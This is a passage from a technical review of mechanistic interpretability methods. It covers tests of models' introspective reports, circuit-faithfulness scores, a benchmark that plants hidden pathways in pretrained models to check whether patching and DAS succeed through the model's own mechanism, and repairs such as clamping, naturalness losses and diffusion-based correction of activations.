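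A model can also report an injected thought when nothing has been injected. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that, with a slightly reworded prompt, Gemma claimed to detect one for 93% of ordinary pictures. The supposed thought was typically an association with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. With the original prompt there were almost no false alarms, but showing an unrelated object during a real injection cut the rate of correct reports from 34.7% to 2.7%.

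In one experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's own reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also injected the word's concept into Claude's states from before the reply, Claude more often said that the word was intentional. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect. This suggests that Claude's normal answer depends partly on its earlier states. But Claude may be working out afresh what it would probably have said, using states that now contain "bread", rather than recalling an intention.

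A model's reports about its natural states are difficult to test directly because the text determines the state. In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed models sentences with labels calculated from the models' own states, then asked them to label new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that, for one kind of label, a classifier with access only to the initial token vectors did at least as well as the model. For another kind, when the labels no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. A correct answer therefore did not prove that the model had observed its own states. Injection solves this problem by changing the state while the text stays the same, but the resulting state is unnatural.

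Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o, without injecting any concepts, to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. When asked how heavily they weighed each factor, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. The models never saw the preferences written down, so they could not have taken the answers from text alone. However, the training may have stored facts about the preferences that the models could later recall, so the result does not show that they observed their states while choosing.

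## Tests and repairs for misleading interventions

Nobody knows exactly how a real language model arrives at its answers, so researchers usually cannot check whether an intervention succeeded for the right reason. Barez and colleagues point out that the field has no widely accepted standard for evaluating its methods. They also leave open whether a mechanistic explanation can be objectively right.

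One response is to study models with a deliberately built-in mechanism, such as those produced by Tracr, the compiler mentioned earlier. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a later collection, as containing more realistic transformers with known circuits. But a known circuit is only useful if the score used to compare circuits can distinguish good ones from bad ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on two scores. The first was faithfulness, defined here as how closely a circuit's probabilities match the full model's when everything outside the circuit receives replacement values. The second was how often the circuit gives the same answer as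 the full model on new prompts.

The two scores often disagreed. On the "greater than" task, the more faithful circuit was worse at reproducing the model's answers in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because one score compares whole distributions and the other only the top answer. The second score also always used values from other prompts, so it does not directly measure the natural mechanism either. The replacement values still seem partly responsible, because when Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs with a persistently wrong ranking, restoring some of the intact model's signals corrected 96 of them.

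### Planting a hidden pathway in a real model

Liu and Chen add a hidden pathway to a pretrained model, so they know exactly which interventions depend on that pathway without having to know the model's natural mechanism. They do this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with two tasks. In the verb task, the model continues phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues phrases such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

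A planted unit reads one direction $u$ in the input $x$ of a later MLP layer:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b), \qquad b = \max_{\text{prompts}} (u \cdot x) + \delta.$$

The threshold $b$ is higher than the largest value on any benchmark prompt by a margin $\delta$ of 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations. The unit is therefore inactive on every benchmark prompt and doesn't change the model's behavior on them. For example, if the natural values have a standard deviation of 1 and a maximum of 4, and $\delta$ is 0.5, the threshold is 4.5. An edit that raises the value to 5.5 then exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation. In most of the experiments, an excess of this size shifts the logit difference by about 3, which changes the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 20.

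Each modified model contains 24 such units. Half of them read directions along which natural states vary a lot, so an edit can activate them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions with little natural variation. There are four families of pathway:

- **Silent** pathways consist of new units that write directly to the output.
- **Hijacking** pathways push one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
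- **Distributed** pathways spread the same push over 64 existing neurons.
- **In-range** pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

Checking individual units reveals edits that use silent, hijacking or distributed pathways, because these edits drive some units outside their natural range. It does not reveal edits that use in-range pathways, which keep every unit within that range.

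Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. The interventions included whole-state patching, mean-difference patching at various strengths and several versions of DAS. Liu and Chen repeated them with the planted pathways switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

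### Distance from natural states

The obvious warning sign is an edited state that lies far from the natural ones. Liu and Chen tested whether this distance could distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They measured performance with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tends to give genuine successes the higher scores.

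On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states both had AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. An AUROC of 0.21 means that the genuine success is further from the natural states than the wrong-mechanism success in 79% of pairs. On the verb task, neither measure had an AUROC above 0.62.

The likely reason is that a large edit in a genuine direction changes the answer with or without the planted pathway, and so counts as genuine, while a smaller edit may change it only with the pathway. The benchmark probably exaggerates this pattern, because it includes mean-difference edits at up to five times their normal strength and the planted units have a strong effect. Distance also did better when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and tested how well it identified those that drew most of their margin from a pathway.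 In that test, distance to the nearest natural state had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.84. But researchers mainly need to know which successful interventions to trust, and distance did little to identify them.

Grant and colleagues propose a test that also considers how the departure affects the network's outputs. They fit a surface to the natural states near the edited one, take the part of the edited state that lies off this surface, and add it to other natural states. If any output changes by more than a chosen tolerance, they classify the departure as harmful. Liu and Chen compared the methods in a small artificial network, at thresholds that caught 90% of the harmful edits. This test wrongly flagged 4% of harmless edits, while tests based only on distance flagged 93–100%. In the language models it was unreliable, with AUROCs from 0.23 to 0.87.

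Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, combines distance and effect size in a software library for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's natural outputs and calculates the Mahalanobis distance of a patched output $a$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}.$$

This compares a departure with the natural variation in the same direction, unlike a measure of the change's overall size. If $D$ is more than 2, the library labels the departure pernicious when the patch changes the score by at least 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and harmless when the effect is smaller.

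Both thresholds are questionable. For states drawn from the fitted distribution, the squared distance $D^2$ averages to the number of dimensions. The reward models in the paper have 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary state would have a distance of about 64. Unless the code rescales the distance, a limit of 2 would flag nearly every state. The second threshold treats a large effect as a sign of a problem, but a genuine intervention should also have a large effect. Nadaf calls the tool a partial mitigation, and none of the paper's experiments test how well the labels work.

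### A test further downstream

Instead of judging the edited state, Liu and Chen's own test examines what the later layers do with it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, ignoring the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Make the intervention, and note the model's answer and its logit difference, LD.
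3. Make the same intervention again, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A neuron above its range gets the highest value in the range, and one below gets the lowest. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the earlier ones.
4. Divide the lost margin by the typical margin on natural prompts.

With $\mathrm{LD}_c$ for the logit difference after clamping, the result is the hidden-pathway contribution:

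$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_c)\big)}{\mathrm{median}\,|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{natural}}|}.$$

If an edited run favors "she" by 5 logits, clamping reduces the margin to 1, and the typical natural margin is 4, the contribution is $(5 - 1)/4 = 1$.

The hand-built three-unit circuit described earlier shows why clamping can work when distance fails. The two edited states were equally far from the natural ones, so distance could not tell them apart. One changed class through unit 3, which is normally silent. Clamping sets that unit back to zero, and the class change disappears. The other changed class through unit 1, whose value of 0.25 also occurs naturally, so its class change remains after clamping.

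In the language models, the test identified wrong-mechanism successes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways. These scores are limited evidence for the test because these pathways produce exactly the kind of activity that it removes. For silent pathways, the natural range is zero, so clamping to it does almost the same thing as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen defined the right answer. They treat these results as a sanity check and an upper bound.

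In-range pathways are the harder case. For these, Liu and Chen also tried a version that first projects each layer's activations onto a surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural ones with the same answer, and only then clamps them. The projection can remove an unnatural combination even if each neuron has an ordinary value. These are the AUROCs for in-range pathways:

| Model and task | Nearest natural state | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
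|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, verb | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, verb | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, verb | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, verb | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helped in all three larger models, but on Qwen's gender task no method was reliably better than guessing. Small differences in the table mean little. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

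### Trained subspaces use the planted pathways

DAS is trained only to produce the intended output, so nothing in its training favors the natural mechanism. Liu and Chen trained a one-dimensional version on models with planted pathways and counted the successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin. On the gender task, such cases made up 81–100% of successes for the three visible families, depending on the model.

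On the verb task, it was much lower in GPT-2 (0.2–7%) but reached 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen. In-range pathways accounted for only 6–25% of successes on the gender task. So training seems to use a hidden pathway when that is easier than using the model's own mechanism, and we can't tell from a high success rate which of the two it has used.

Liu and Chen also repeated the test with a restriction meant to rule out genuine success. They prevented DAS from using the 32 directions along which the natural states vary most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. When visible pathways were present, DAS still succeeded in 8–26% of cases on the gender task, and 76–100% of these successes came mainly from the pathways. This reproduces the illusion Makelov and colleagues described, in a setting where the cause is known.

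The results on the verb task partly support their critics. In the two Pythia models, restricted DAS succeeded in 16–24% of cases with visible pathways, but the pathways dominated only 20–51% of those successes. Removing 32 directions probably left some of the genuine signal in place, as expected if a feature is spread over many directions. Success outside the expected subspace therefore does not prove an illusion.

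### How often unmodified models show the same signs

The planted pathways show what can happen when an easy shortcut exists, but not how often real models contain one. Liu and Chen therefore ran the clamping test on the unmodified models and added the indirect object task for all of them except Pythia-1.4B. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than one typical natural margin. They flagged at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task for whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

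Restricted DAS gave a similar result in most cases. When Liu and Chen excluded only one main direction of variation, along with the direction ordinary DAS had found, restricted DAS succeeded in 24–33% of cases in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. They flagged none of the 2,232 successes.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four main directions excluded, Liu and Chen flagged 30–32% of the successes on the verb task and 12–14% on the gender task. All the flagged successes came from edits at the last token in layer 20 and involved neurons that are normally active but had left their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the model's true mechanism, and clamping can exaggerate a dependence if later layers react to the clamping. The counts are also small, such as 49 of 154 successes on the verb task.

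Applying the same threshold to the models with planted pathways shows what the test could have missed. The threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those through in-range ones. If natural hidden pathways resembled the visible ones, the true rate of wrong-mechanism successes for standard interventions would be only about 1%. But the test provides almost no evidence about natural pathways that resemble the in-range ones.

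The low rate does not settle the dispute over illusory subspaces either. Liu and Chen edited only the residual stream, where illusory directions are probably less common, while Makelov and colleagues found theirs inside an MLP. The clamping test would probably miss that direction anyway, because the test clamps only MLP neurons and the direction affects the answer through the name mover heads. In the two largest models, the test also covered only every second MLP layer. The results do suggest that simple interventions on the residual stream seldom depend on units outside their normal range, at least on short template sentences.

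### Training interventions to produce more natural states

If training leads DAS to an unnatural solution, one remedy is to change what the training rewards. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent loss, which Satchel Grant introduced in 2025. For each patched state, they look for natural states that already have the values the patch should produce. If a patch should combine the source's sentiment with the base's formality, the target $h_{\text{CL}}$ is the average state of real texts with that sentiment and that formality. The loss is

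$$L_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\tilde h \cdot h_{\text{CL}}}{\lVert \tilde h \rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{CL}} \rVert}.$$

The first term penalizes distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The total loss is $\epsilon L_{\text{CL}} + L_{\text{DAS}}$, where $\epsilon$ sets the weight given to naturalness.

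In the 7-billion-parameter model on the price task, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In the artificial network with ten classes, training on a version of the new loss alone produced the more natural states reported earlier. Grant and colleagues also trained subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another group with different spacing. The subspaces trained on the new loss transferred better than those trained on the output.

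Across 30 trained subspaces, the distance from natural states explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. But the effect was small. On the fitted line, the difference in distance between the two methods in the earlier experiment would correspond to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The runs also used different losses, so the correlation does not establish that the distance caused the better transfer.

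The method needs natural states with the right combination of values. If very positive texts are never formal, there are no states to average for a very positive, formal text, and this is the kind of combination that makes patching unnatural. In the price experiment such states were rare, so Grant and colleagues had to generate suitable inputs. The average can also fall in the wrong class. In their hand-built circuit, the average of the two natural class A states has a score of zero, so a patch that matched this target perfectly would produce class B. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing the distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

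Liu and Chen instead add a penalty to the DAS loss that grows as the MLP activations in later layers move away from the subspace of natural activations for the intended answer. They tested this only in GPT-2 small, at one layer. The table shows the results on the gender task for the three visible families.

| Version of DAS | Success rate | Successes mainly through planted pathways |
|---|---|---|
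| Ordinary | 94–98% | 98.5–100% |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 87–89% | 4.5–4.7% |
| Restricted | 34.5–66% | 100% |
| Restricted, with penalty | 17–41% | 92–100% |

With the penalty, training found the model's own mechanism with little loss of success, provided that this mechanism was available. When the restriction excluded it, the penalty prevented some false successes but left many others. A researcher who searches in the wrong place can therefore still find a convincing direction. The experiment also provides little evidence about in-range pathways, because DAS did not rely on them even without the penalty.

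### Learned models of natural states

Other repairs change the edit itself rather than its training objective. For the days of the week or the mean of a list of numbers, researchers can steer along a curve fitted through average states, as in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* and Sarfati and colleagues' work. Concepts without an obvious order need a more general description of where natural states lie.

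Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, estimate this separately around each state. They aim to erase one concept, such as gender, without damaging the others. They train a nonlinear probe for the concept and find the direction in which moving a state would change the probe's prediction. They then find the state's nearest natural neighbors, keep only the part of the move that lies along directions in which those neighbors vary, and limit the move's length to a fraction of the state's average distance to the neighbors. They repeat these steps many times and retrain the probe at intervals.

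Avitan and colleagues added this procedure to earlier erasure methods in 119 settings with text and images, including 13 language models. According to their probe measurements, this removed more of the target concept with little extra damage to other concepts. These results support using the procedure to protect other information, but they do not show how a model would compute with the edited states.

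Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion states from the middle layer of a Llama model. During training they mix a natural state $z_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon,$$

and the diffusion model learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the state to the noise. By following this direction backwards in small steps, it can turn pure noise into a new state that resembles the natural ones.

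To correct a steered state, Luo and colleagues add the steering vector as usual, mix the result with an equal share of noise ($t = 0.5$), and remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise is supposed to blur the unnatural details and leave the broad content intact. More noise allows a stronger correction but loses more of the original state.

Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets, to measure how natural the generated states were. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the distance from real states was 5.93 for generated states and 6.91 for a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. Two sets of real states differed by only 2.60, so the generated ones were still recognizably different. When the researchers added noise to ordinary states, denoised them and put them back into the model, its prediction loss rose by 0.051, compared with 0.198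 for the autoencoder's reconstructions.

The correction also improved steering. Luo and colleagues tested 500 random autoencoder features and vectors for three personality traits, and another language model rated the resulting texts. At the same level of fluency, texts produced with the correction expressed the intended concept more strongly. With a vector for an "evil" persona, they could raise the strength from 2 to 3 without reducing fluency, but the fluency score was only 34 out of 100 at both settings. Larger diffusion models gave better results, and the improvement had not clearly leveled off.

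These tests assess the quality of the text but not the mechanism that produced it. The diffusion model also doesn't take the prompt as input, so it may turn an edited state into one that is common in web text but does not fit the rest of the sentence. The noise changes more than the steered concept, so an experiment that uses the correction to support a causal claim should also apply it to unsteered states, to see how much of the effect comes from the correction alone. Luo and colleagues list as limitations that the method handles only one token and one layer at a time and is not conditioned on the original state. They also suggest using the diffusion model's loss to detect unusual states, but this loss would also be measured at the edited site, so it could have the same weakness as the distances that Liu and Chen tested.

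### Why a natural state does not guarantee the natural mechanism

A small departure from natural states can have a large effect if the later layers are sensitive to it. If moving a state by one unit of distance changes the logit difference by at most $K$, then an edited state within distance $d$ of a natural one can have a logit difference that is up to $Kd$ higher or lower. A small $d$ is therefore reassuring only if $K$ is also small. A planted unit in Liu and Chen's benchmark changes the logit difference by about 3 per standard deviation, so exceeding its threshold by half a standard deviation adds about 1.5 to the logit difference and multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

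An edited state can be entirely natural and still support a false claim. With the map that Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained to link gender to verb number, patching "the woman" into "the man" can produce a state like the one for "the women". The model may then choose "are" in the normal way, so neither a distance measure nor the clamping test would detect a problem.

A natural state can also be in an unnatural context, as when whole-state patching puts it next to states from a different sentence. A model of single states cannot detect this mismatch. Liu and Chen's test might detect some of its effects, but only those that appear in MLP neurons at the last token.

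Naturalness is therefore only one thing to check, and the other checks depend on the claim. An effect produced by a trained intervention should be compared with whole-state patching at the same site, as Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend. If a study reuses a component's effect in a different context, the four-point test by Kadu and colleagues can show whether changing another component alters that effect. Each of the controls for the natural mechanism in the last row can expose a particular error, but passing all of them would not be proof.

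| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| Changing this part can control the output | New prompts and contexts; other vectors of the same size; effects on unrelated outputs |
| The model needs this part for the task | Several replacement values; a comparison with later components frozen and free to respond |
| This trained direction carries a particular variable | Whole-state patching at the same site; frozen attention; new examples; a deliberately false hypothesis for comparison |
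| This part's effect stays the same when another part changes | Ablation and restoration; the four-point test |
| The model normally produces its answer through this part | The relevant controls above; an edit of natural size; clamping of later units, with and without projection |
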